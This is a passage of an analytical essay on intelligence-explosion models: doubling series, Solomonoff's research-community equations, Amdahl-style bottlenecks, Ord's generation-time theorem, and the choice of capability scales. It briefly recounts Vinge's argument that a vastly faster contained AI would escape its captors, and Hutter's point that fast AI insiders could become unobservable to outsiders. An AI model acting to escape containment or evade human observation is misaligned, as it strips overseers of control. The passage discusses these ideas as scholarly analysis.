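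The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes this kind of self-improvement as already emerging at the leading AI companies, where AI systems automate more and more of their own development. According to Ken Huang's summary of an essay by Anthropic, people built the company's early models by hand. Chatbots then supplied fragments of code, coding agents began to edit whole files, and newer agents run code and delegate work to other agents. In the final step, not yet reached, agents would build and train models themselves. Each step removes one bottleneck and exposes another. Once an agent can write the code, for example, the slow part may be finding out why it doesn't work.

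Yampolskiy would class this as indirect self-improvement for as long as people remain part of the team. Human researchers can notice that a test measures the wrong thing, or abandon an approach that has stopped producing gains. But while the Darwin Gödel Machine can discard a bad copy of itself and try another, a company that trains a bad model loses more time and computing power. Each round of improvement also takes longer, because it includes a training run.

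Yudkowsky's chip-design test can be applied to such a company by taking away its AI systems and seeing how much its research slows down. If the staff could carry on almost as before, they would be like Intel's engineers with old computers. If most of the research stopped, the company would be closer to the engineers who run on their own chips, and a better model would speed up work on the next one.

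## How machine thinking could outpace human time

The speed argument for a computational singularity builds on the idea of minds that get faster but no cleverer, like Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, who run on the chips they design and speed up with each generation. A program that does the same mental work as a person but runs *s* times as fast gets through *s* subjective years of thought in one calendar year. At a million times human speed, a subjective year takes about 32 seconds and a subjective century about 53 minutes. If a human colleague took ten minutes to answer a question, 19 subjective years would pass for the program.

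### The doubling series

The best-known form of the argument is in "Staring Into The Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites*, a message of 18 November. As Hutter quotes it, the essay begins with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. It then restates this as a doubling every two years of work, since chips improve only when somebody works on them, and, once AI systems do the research, every two *subjective* years of work.

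Suppose AI systems start at human speed, and each doubling of their speed takes them two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total, *S* = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is finite. The terms after the first add up to half of *S*, so *S* = 2 + *S*/2, which gives *S* = 4 years.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Time left before the four-year limit | Speed afterwards |
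|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times human |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about a million times |

Twenty doublings take the AI researchers forty subjective years of work, as long as the same number would take human engineers on the same two-year schedule. The doublings accelerate only in calendar time, because the AI researchers fit more and more of their own years into each calendar year.

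The four-year figure assumes that the researchers get no faster until each doubling is complete. If their speed rose smoothly as they worked, they would reach the limit after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time is still finite if speed, instead of doubling each generation, grows only with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows in direct proportion to that number.

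The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reports in *The Singularity* that the essay predicted a singularity by 2021, and that in later work Yudkowsky endorsed neither this date nor the argument from hardware trends. The failed date doesn't refute the series, which starts only when AI systems match human engineers. The weak point is the second rewording, which assumes that thinking is the only part of making a faster chip that takes time. The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought as the last, but sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour.

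### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, published a mathematical model of the process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits him with the two-year series, but in his model the machines increase the number of researchers and need not think any faster. Chalmers calls this a "population explosion".

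The model begins when people have a machine that can solve problems about as well as a human in several fields, including computer science. They spend a steady sum every year on copies of it. The copies join the human computer scientists and help to make computing cheaper, so the next year's money buys more copies. Solomonoff used three quantities:

- *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial together. It is 1 at the start.
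- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- *R* is the rate of spending. At *R* = 1, a year's money at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

Two equations connect them:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the research community grows at a rate equal to the rate of spending times the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, which makes the constant *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. A community twice as large would double it in two years.

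A few lines of algebra combine the two equations:

1. The second equation is another way of writing d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*.
2. By the first equation, *x* = (1/*R*) d*c*/d*t*. Substituting this on the right-hand side gives d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*) *c* d*c*/d*t*.
3. Integrating both sides, with *c* and *x* both starting at 1, gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*).
4. Putting this back into the first equation gives d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

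Because of the squared term, when a large community becomes ten times larger, it grows about a hundred times as fast. At any positive rate of spending, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time.

| Rate of spending, *R* | Years to infinity, according to Solomonoff | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff's figures are slightly too high, but correcting them doesn't change the pattern. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because money matters mainly at the beginning. At *R* = 0.1, the community takes about 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, six weeks before the equation gives an infinite size.

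He thought *R* = 0.1 was a realistic rate. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars. He equated the whole computer science community with 10,000 such machines, which would cost 100 billion dollars. If prices halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. A budget of ten million dollars a year would then buy a tenth of a community in the first year.

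Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. To convey what that would mean, he asked readers to imagine a century of novelties, among them relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year.

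He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. Past declines had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw several candidates for the next few, but for technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do far more than *n* times the science. Human scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, whereas the parts of a large machine could access one another in full detail. Economists who model research, by contrast, usually assume that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work.

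Solomonoff's extra researchers also can't replace Yudkowsky's faster ones in every case. Chan and colleagues point out that people must solve some problems in sequence, which is one reason even unlimited research labour could not produce infinite progress. A thousand new mathematicians are little help with the second step of a proof if it depends on a first step that nobody has finished. One mathematician who thinks a thousand times as fast could complete every step in a thousandth of the time.

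### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge used the factor of a million to argue that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner confined to a house, with limited data going in and out, whose captors think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, with years to think, would surely find a way to escape. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would last about five minutes for the captors.

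Vinge called a human-like but fast mind "weak superhumanity". He expected it to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, although at a million times human speed, three weeks would be more than 57,000 subjective years. He also thought that any mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which would pass in a day or two of outside time at that speed.

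A mind with "strong superhumanity" would be better than a human one as well as faster. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he thought it would differ profoundly from one that was only faster. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed, for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the fuller text of the same paper, adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes only the weak kind.

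The dog example makes it plausible that speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks altogether, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of a fast human mind. People went from stone tools to computers with much the same brains because they could write down what they learned and build on it, which dogs can't do. A community of fast, human-like minds could presumably do the same. It might also use the extra time to work out how to build a better mind, and then weak superhumanity would lead to strong superhumanity.

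Like Hutter, Chalmers separates speed from intelligence, and he notes that either could explode without the other. He then combines the two by supposing that every two subjective years, a machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without the gain in speed, intelligence would take more than 14 years to double, which is hardly an explosion. With it, ten generations take just under four years and produce machines that are 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. If the process could continue without limit, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Nearly all the suddenness comes from the gain in speed. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and it presupposes a numerical scale of intelligence.

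### Who would notice

Hutter asked what a speed explosion would be like for the "insiders" who take part in it, software minds living in a virtual world, and for the "outsiders" who watch, ordinary people whose thinking has not accelerated.

If the insiders use their extra computing power to speed up themselves and their surroundings equally, they can't tell that anything has changed, because their clocks, conversations and experiments keep pace with their thoughts. They would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, where people would seem slower but no less intelligent. If speed went to infinity, the insiders could live through an endless future while the outside universe gradually came to a halt.

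For a while, outsiders could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion. But at a thousand times human speed, an hour of the insiders' activity would take about six weeks to replay, so the outsiders would fall further behind every day. Eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter adds that insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. He compares the view from outside to watching a black hole from a safe distance. The insiders could still feed people information, but only as fast as a human brain could absorb it.

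Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, since insiders would feel no change and outsiders would soon be unable to follow what was happening. This seems too strong for any community that still deals with the outside world. Outsiders might not understand the discussions that lead to a new drug, but they could tell whether it cures patients. The insiders would notice too, if they needed anything from outside. At a million times human speed, a three-month wait for chips would feel to them like 250,000 years.

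Extra computing power might instead support more insiders. Individuals would not get faster, but the society might produce more inventions per calendar year. Hutter thought such a society might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

Hutter's third case is a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. This case is the closest to an AI that does research on the physical world. Such a mind can think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets fewer observations per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. A fast astronomer could analyse last night's images in many more ways but would still have to wait until the next clear night for new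 ones.

### How fast matter can compute

Physics limits the speed of any computer. According to Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* elementary operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number from quantum mechanics. This limit follows from a theorem by Margolus and Levitin.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied such limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its maximum speed is calculated by treating its entire mass as available energy, using *E* = *mc*². *Molecular Electronics* gives the result as about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. This is only an upper limit, because no ordinary solid object can use all its mass as energy. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* takes gravity into account,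 which lowers the limit about a thousandfold for a computer that does many operations in parallel and about a billionfold for one that does them in sequence. The same paper estimates that a more realistic machine, which stores its data in atomic nuclei, could do about 10<sup>39</sup> operations a second in sequence.

These limits are so high that they would hardly delay a speed explosion. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is rough, because arithmetic operations are more complicated than Lloyd's elementary ones, but even the limit for atomic nuclei is some 10<sup>23</sup> times the brain's rate, or about 76 doublings. In Yudkowsky's series, the 76th doubling would end a tiny fraction of a second before the four years were up. This supports Hutter and Chalmers's view that infinite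 speed is physically impossible but there is room for an enormous increase.

The speed of light is a more difficult constraint, because signals take longer to cross a larger computer. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, from an outward one, in which the computer expands to use more and more matter. A signal needs about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, which is nearly 12 subjective hours for a mind running at a million times human speed. With that delay, the whole computer could hardly work as a single fast mind, though it could hold a vast number of separate ones.

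Practical limits have appeared much sooner than physical ones. The clock rates of ordinary processors stopped doubling in the mid-2000s, at a few billion cycles a second. Since then, chips have improved mostly by doing more operations at once. This favours Solomonoff's version of the argument, because parallel hardware can run additional artificial researchers more easily than it can speed up a single one.

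### How fast AI systems read and write

AI companies have nonetheless found ways to make individual models faster. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI began to offer selected customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 34,000 words a minute, about 850 times as fast as someone who types 40 words a minute. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need more than two hours to read what the model writes in one minute at that speed. At its standard speed, the model writes about 2,400 words a minute, ten times as fast as this person reads. Models usually read faster than they write, because they can process the words of a prompt in parallel but have to produce an answer one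 token at a time.

The fast version runs on Cerebras chips. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, wrote for Cerebras that this version is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and loses no quality. Other companies had already started to sell speed separately from intelligence. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes a mode Anthropic launched in February 2026, in which customers pay extra to run the same model at two and a half times the speed. These products are small examples of Chalmers's distinction, since the model gets faster but no more intelligent.

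Chan and colleagues provide a better measure of thinking speed than typing does. They estimate that a model writes about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's eight-hour day of work, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes 11 minutes, so the model is about 43 times as fast as the researcher. Given the uncertainty in the token count, it could be anywhere from about 4 to about 430 times as fast. At the standard speed, the central estimate is only about three times as fast.

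These figures cover only the time the model spends writing, on work it can do. They suggest that AI systems already think faster than people on such work, but even the most generous estimate is less than 1/2,000 of Vinge's millionfold speedup.

### The part of the cycle that does not speed up

A model that works as an agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and tries again. Journal du Net notes that each call to the model has to wait for the previous one to finish, so delays add up and faster writing shortens the whole job. OpenAI says that research teams that used to run experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning could instead get through several rounds in a working day. That gain is considerable but probably smaller than the fourteenfold gain in writing speed, because a faster model doesn't shorten the time programs take to run or people take to decide what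 to do next.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much such delays matter. If a fraction *f* of a cycle takes a fixed time and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole cycle becomes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times as fast. For example, if a research cycle consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for a factory, thinking ten times as fast shortens it from 100 days to 19. Thinking a million times as fast shortens it to 10 days and about 8 seconds. The cycle can't take less than 10 days however fast the researchers think, so it speeds up at most tenfold.

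| Share of the cycle that cannot speed up | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The same correction changes the doubling series. Suppose that a tenth of the original two-year cycle, about ten weeks, cannot speed up. The first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes 1.1 years instead of one, and later ones shrink toward a minimum of about ten weeks, so the total time no longer converges. After four years, when the original series reaches infinite speed, the researchers have completed three doublings and are eight times as fast as at the start.

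Speed still grows rapidly from then on, doubling roughly every ten weeks, or increasing about 32-fold a year. After ten years, the researchers would be about four billion times as fast as people. A fixed delay thus keeps speed from becoming infinite and postpones the steepest growth, but the result would still be extraordinary if each cycle really doubled the speed of thought.

The fixed part might also shrink. Researchers with centuries of subjective time between experiments would plan each one carefully, replace some with simulations and look for quicker ways to make chips. If they could halve the waiting time in every cycle along with the thinking time, the original four-year series would return. But some delays are harder to shorten than others, and training a new model can currently take three months or more.

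Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on how much research a community could do even with unlimited computing power:

*L*(1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

Here *L* is the amount of human labour, *α* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and *σ* measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. If extra work can't make up for a shortfall at all, *σ* is 0 and the limit is *L*/(1 − *α*), which has the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, research capacity can then reach at most ten times what the people could manage alone, or a hundred times if *σ* is 0.5.

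This formula doesn't include the speed of the computers. Unless the number of people grows, the limit rises only when AI learns to do new tasks, so a pure speed explosion would stall at whatever work was left to humans. But in this model, gains in ability don't sustain an acceleration by themselves. Efficiency also has to improve, because it supplies the growing population of automated researchers.

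## When growth in a model reaches infinity in finite time

Yudkowsky's doubling series and Solomonoff's equations both reach infinity at a definite date, but a fixed delay of ten weeks in every cycle keeps the doubling series finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out which kinds of growth reach infinity in finite time and which are only very fast.

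### Power laws

Many recent models of recursive self-improvement use an equation of this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ, *A* is a measure of AI capability, *k* is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If *p* is 0, there is no feedback and capability grows linearly. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles its rate of growth, so growth is exponential. Any value below 1 gives slower than exponential growth, and any value above 1 makes capability reach infinity in finite time.

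The exponent often comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology *A* grows at the rate *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>. *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, and *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. But if AI systems do all the research, research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. More efficient software then means more researchers, and *p* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. This exceeds 1 if *λ* is larger than *β*, which depends on how strongly returns to research diminish.

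The simplest explosive case has *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* = 1 at the start, with time in years. It takes three lines to solve:

1. The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*² is another way of writing d*A*/*A*² = d*t*.
2. Integrating both sides from the start gives 1 − 1/*A* = *t*.
3. Rearranging gives *A* = 1/(1 − *t*).

Capability is 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years. It reaches 1,000 about nine hours before the year ends. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at exactly one year the formula divides by zero.

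Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised by how little feedback it takes for growth to reach infinity in finite time. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, so that *V* = *e*<sup>*W*</sup>. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought this link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic, because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect, so he weakened it. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If it grows with the square of knowledge, because there are more computers and each one is faster, both again reach infinity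 at a finite date.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then tried exponents closer to 1. With *p* = (*n* + 1)/*n*, capability is (*n*/(*n* − *t*))<sup>*n*</sup>, which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. With an exponent of 1.01 (*n* = 100), capability still becomes infinite, but only after a hundred years. For a long time, this curve is hard to tell from an exponential. After ten years it has reached about 38,000, while the exponential with *p* = 1 has reached about 22,000. Noisy measurements of AI progress might not be enough to distinguish the two.

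Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018) that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post, pointing out that world population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. If the growth had been exponential, the percentage would have stayed the same.

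In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had already fitted this history with a curve close to the *p* = 2 case. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

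On a curve of this kind, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from three billion in 1960, it would have reached 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The actual figures were lower, at about 5.6, 7.0 and 7.7 billion, because the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell. Christiano was right that super-exponential growth can happen and last for a very long time. But although the curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, its prediction was about three times too high within six decades.

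### Between exponential and infinite

Power laws make it look as if all super-exponential growth must end in infinity. Ord checked whether this is true of growth laws in general by letting the growth rate be any function *f*(*A*). At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times over every level from the start to infinity gives the total time for the climb:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

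If the integral is finite, capability becomes infinite at time *t*\*; otherwise, it grows without limit but remains finite at any given time. The test also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero, because growth would otherwise stop at a finite level.

Ray Kurzweil's preferred law, d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*, fails the test although it is super-exponential. The percentage growth rate of *A* is ln *A*, which rises without limit. But this rate is also the ordinary growth rate of ln *A*, so ln *A* grows in proportion to itself. The logarithm of capability therefore grows exponentially, and capability is an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one year, 20 million after two and 10<sup>20</sup> after three, but it never becomes infinite.

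Such a law could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of *A*, because researchers benefit a little from one another's results. Kurzweil thought historical data already showed this kind of growth, but he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back. He also found a series of laws that fall just short of it. Multiplying *A* ln *A* by the logarithm of the logarithm produces an exponential of an exponential of an exponential, and each further logarithm adds another exponential. None of these laws reaches infinity in finite time, but any of them would if its last factor were raised to a power even slightly above 1.

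The laws in this table all start from *A* = 1 and initially grow at the same rate of one unit a year.

| Growth rate, d*A*/d*t* | *A* after 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | When it reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Never |
| *A*(1 + ln *A*) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | Never |
| *e*<sup>*A* − 1</sup> | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | After 1 year |
| *A*² | 2 | 10 | 100 | After 1 year |
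| *A*(1 + ln *A*)² | 2.7 | 8,103 | About 10<sup>43</sup> | After 1 year |

The second and third laws give almost the same capability after 0.99 years, even though only one of them reaches infinity, four days later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, with *t* in months, which is faster than exponential but always finite. Someone who believed growth followed a power law would take the same three months as a sign that capability was approaching infinity.

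In equations of this type, only a narrow group of laws produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord thought that slight duplication of research, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily push a process out of this group. He would have treated the group as a footnote if the equations had not left out something else.

### Generation time

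In a differential equation, every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to turn an idea into a working model before that model can help with the next idea. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the generation time is the roughly tenth of a second that sound takes to travel back, and the volume rises by one step in each such interval. Steps this short are hard to hear, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

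The stepwise version of d*A*/d*t* = *A*² adds the square of the current capability at the end of each step:

*A*<sub>*n* + 1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *A*<sub>*n*</sub>²

Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then more than three million. Each later term is the previous one plus its square, so every term is finite. The same is true of any other rule that adds a finite amount at each step, however large. If the steps always take the same time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so capability on that date is finite.

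Shorter steps bring the result closer to the continuous curve, which reaches infinity by the end of the year. With a single one-year step, capability at the end of the year is 2. With monthly steps, each adding a twelfth of the square of current capability, it is 6.9. The monthly version never reaches infinity, but that is little reassurance, because capability still reaches about 5.9 million after 18 months and nearly 3 trillion after 19.

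Generation time differs from doubling time. In the sequence above, the step from 42 to 1,806 contains more than five doublings. If each step takes a year, the doubling time during that step is a little over two months, and it shrinks toward zero as the sequence continues, while the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore regards a shrinking doubling time as evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

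### The conditions for a singularity

Ord's theorem covers loops whose steps can get shorter. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the step times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

If the step times don't have a finite total, only finitely many steps can finish before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many steps. Capability can therefore reach infinity in finite time only if the step times have a finite total and the gains don't. These conditions are also sufficient, because infinitely many steps then finish by a definite date, and their gains raise capability past every finite level.

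The first condition requires the steps to shrink fast enough. If the first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the length of the steps approaches zero. But the total time still grows without limit, because the third and fourth steps together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. If the *n*th step takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years instead, the total is finite, at about 101 years.

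The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can even shrink. Gains of 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on are enough, since the same grouping argument shows that they have no finite total. Ord explains this with the gradient of a curve, which is its rise divided by its run. A curve can reach infinity in finite time only if its gradient grows without limit, and in a stepwise process this growth has to come from a shrinking run.

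He shows how sharp the border is with two imaginary loops. In the first, the *n*th step takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, the *n*th step takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n*. By the theorem, only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time. But if the first loop starts at 1, it passes 2,000 in less than two years and reaches a number with 620 digits about three months later. The second takes about a century to reach infinity, and its capability is still below 500 a year before the end. Anyone living through the process would find the first loop far more explosive. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on what happens as quantities approach infinity, and that it may not carry over to a world with finite limits.

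In the theorem, Moravec's border becomes a rule about how quickly successive machines must speed up. Suppose that every generation of machines needs the same amount of thought to design the next. The total design time is then finite only if speed grows faster than the generation number *n*, and also faster than *n* ln *n*, *n* ln *n* ln(ln *n*), and so on through the same series of logarithms. Growth slightly faster than all of these is sufficient, so speed proportional to the square of *n* is more than enough.

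This rule, too, concerns the infinitely long run. If speed grows as *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, the thousandth generation is only 1,072 times as fast as the first, compared with about 6,900 times for *n* ln *n*. Yet only *n*<sup>1.01</sup> meets the condition, because it eventually overtakes *n* ln *n*, at a generation number with more than 280 digits.

### A floor on step time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The AI industry contains many feedback loops of different lengths. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving how large models are trained takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains if the rest of the system stays the same. Self-improving systems could shorten the slower loops considerably, but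 each loop probably has a minimum duration.

Suppose capability doubles after 24 months, then after another 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and that no later doubling can take less than a month. Without the one-month minimum, this would be Yudkowsky's series, in which capability grows without bound as time approaches 48 months. With it, the first five doublings take 46.5 months and multiply capability by 32. Capability then doubles once a month. After 48 months it is 64 times its starting level, and after five years about 260,000 times.

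This growth is only exponential, although it multiplies capability by 4,096 every year. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, that increase would take 24 years.

The result also depends on what each step adds. With a floor on step time, growth becomes linear if every step adds a fixed amount, and exponential if every step adds a fixed percentage, as in the doubling example. If the percentage itself keeps rising, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth stays super-exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord therefore considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the normal case for feedback loops, although it was an unusual case in the continuous equations.

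AI companies make thousands of small changes, many at the same time, so a smooth curve might describe their progress better than a series of distinct generations. Ord addresses this with an equation in which capability grows smoothly but the growth rate depends on capability a fixed time *T* earlier. During the first interval of length *T*, growth depends only on capabilities that existed before the interval began, and these are finite. Capability is therefore finite at the end of the interval, and the same reasoning applies to each later interval. The delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it thus prevents capability from reaching infinity in finite time. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

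### Infinity on one scale, 100% on another

All these equations represent capability as a number, and the choice of measure can create an infinity or remove one. Hutter's perfect chess program did this with an artificial scale, but some ordinary engineering measures do the same.

If an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks and its developers reduce the failure rate by two percentage points a year, the rate falls to 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% and, after five years, zero. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, then to about 17, 25, 50 and finally infinity. The failure rate falls steadily, while the number of tasks per failure follows the same kind of curve as *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Engineers routinely use the second measure in the form of mean time between failures. When it becomes infinite, the system has become completely reliable at one kind of task, which involves nothing impossible.

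A coordinate singularity is an infinity that arises only from the way physicists measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it.

The distinction matters for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon developed by METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord points out that this resembles a mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never fails at the kind of computer work in METR's test. Such a model might still be poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems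 with less computing power.

Replacing a measure with its logarithm is less serious, because it doesn't change whether or when the measure reaches infinity. It can, however, change whether growth is super-exponential. If *A* grows exponentially, ln *A* grows in a straight line, so people with the same data can also disagree about whether progress is accelerating. A measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, stays finite even when an unbounded measure of the same progress goes to infinity.

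### What chess ratings show

The choice of scale is disputed in chess. In the second post of his 2018 series, Felten examined the Elo ratings of the best chess programs, which had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the points in their games. Over the same period, computing capacity had grown exponentially and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, so exponentially growing inputs had produced only linear gains in skill.

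Felten considered what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that a machine's performance as a designer grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Then d*I*/d*t* = ln *I*, where *I* is intelligence, and intelligence would grow roughly as *t* ln *t*, barely faster than a straight line. He found such diminishing returns very plausible, though he said nobody could know for sure, and concluded that Good was not justified in calling an explosion unquestionable.

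Ord makes a point that answers this kind of argument, although he doesn't name Felten. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The top programs gained about 50 points a year, so on the basic measure their strength grew exponentially. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent were multiplied by 1.33 each year, or by more than 5,000 over 30 years.

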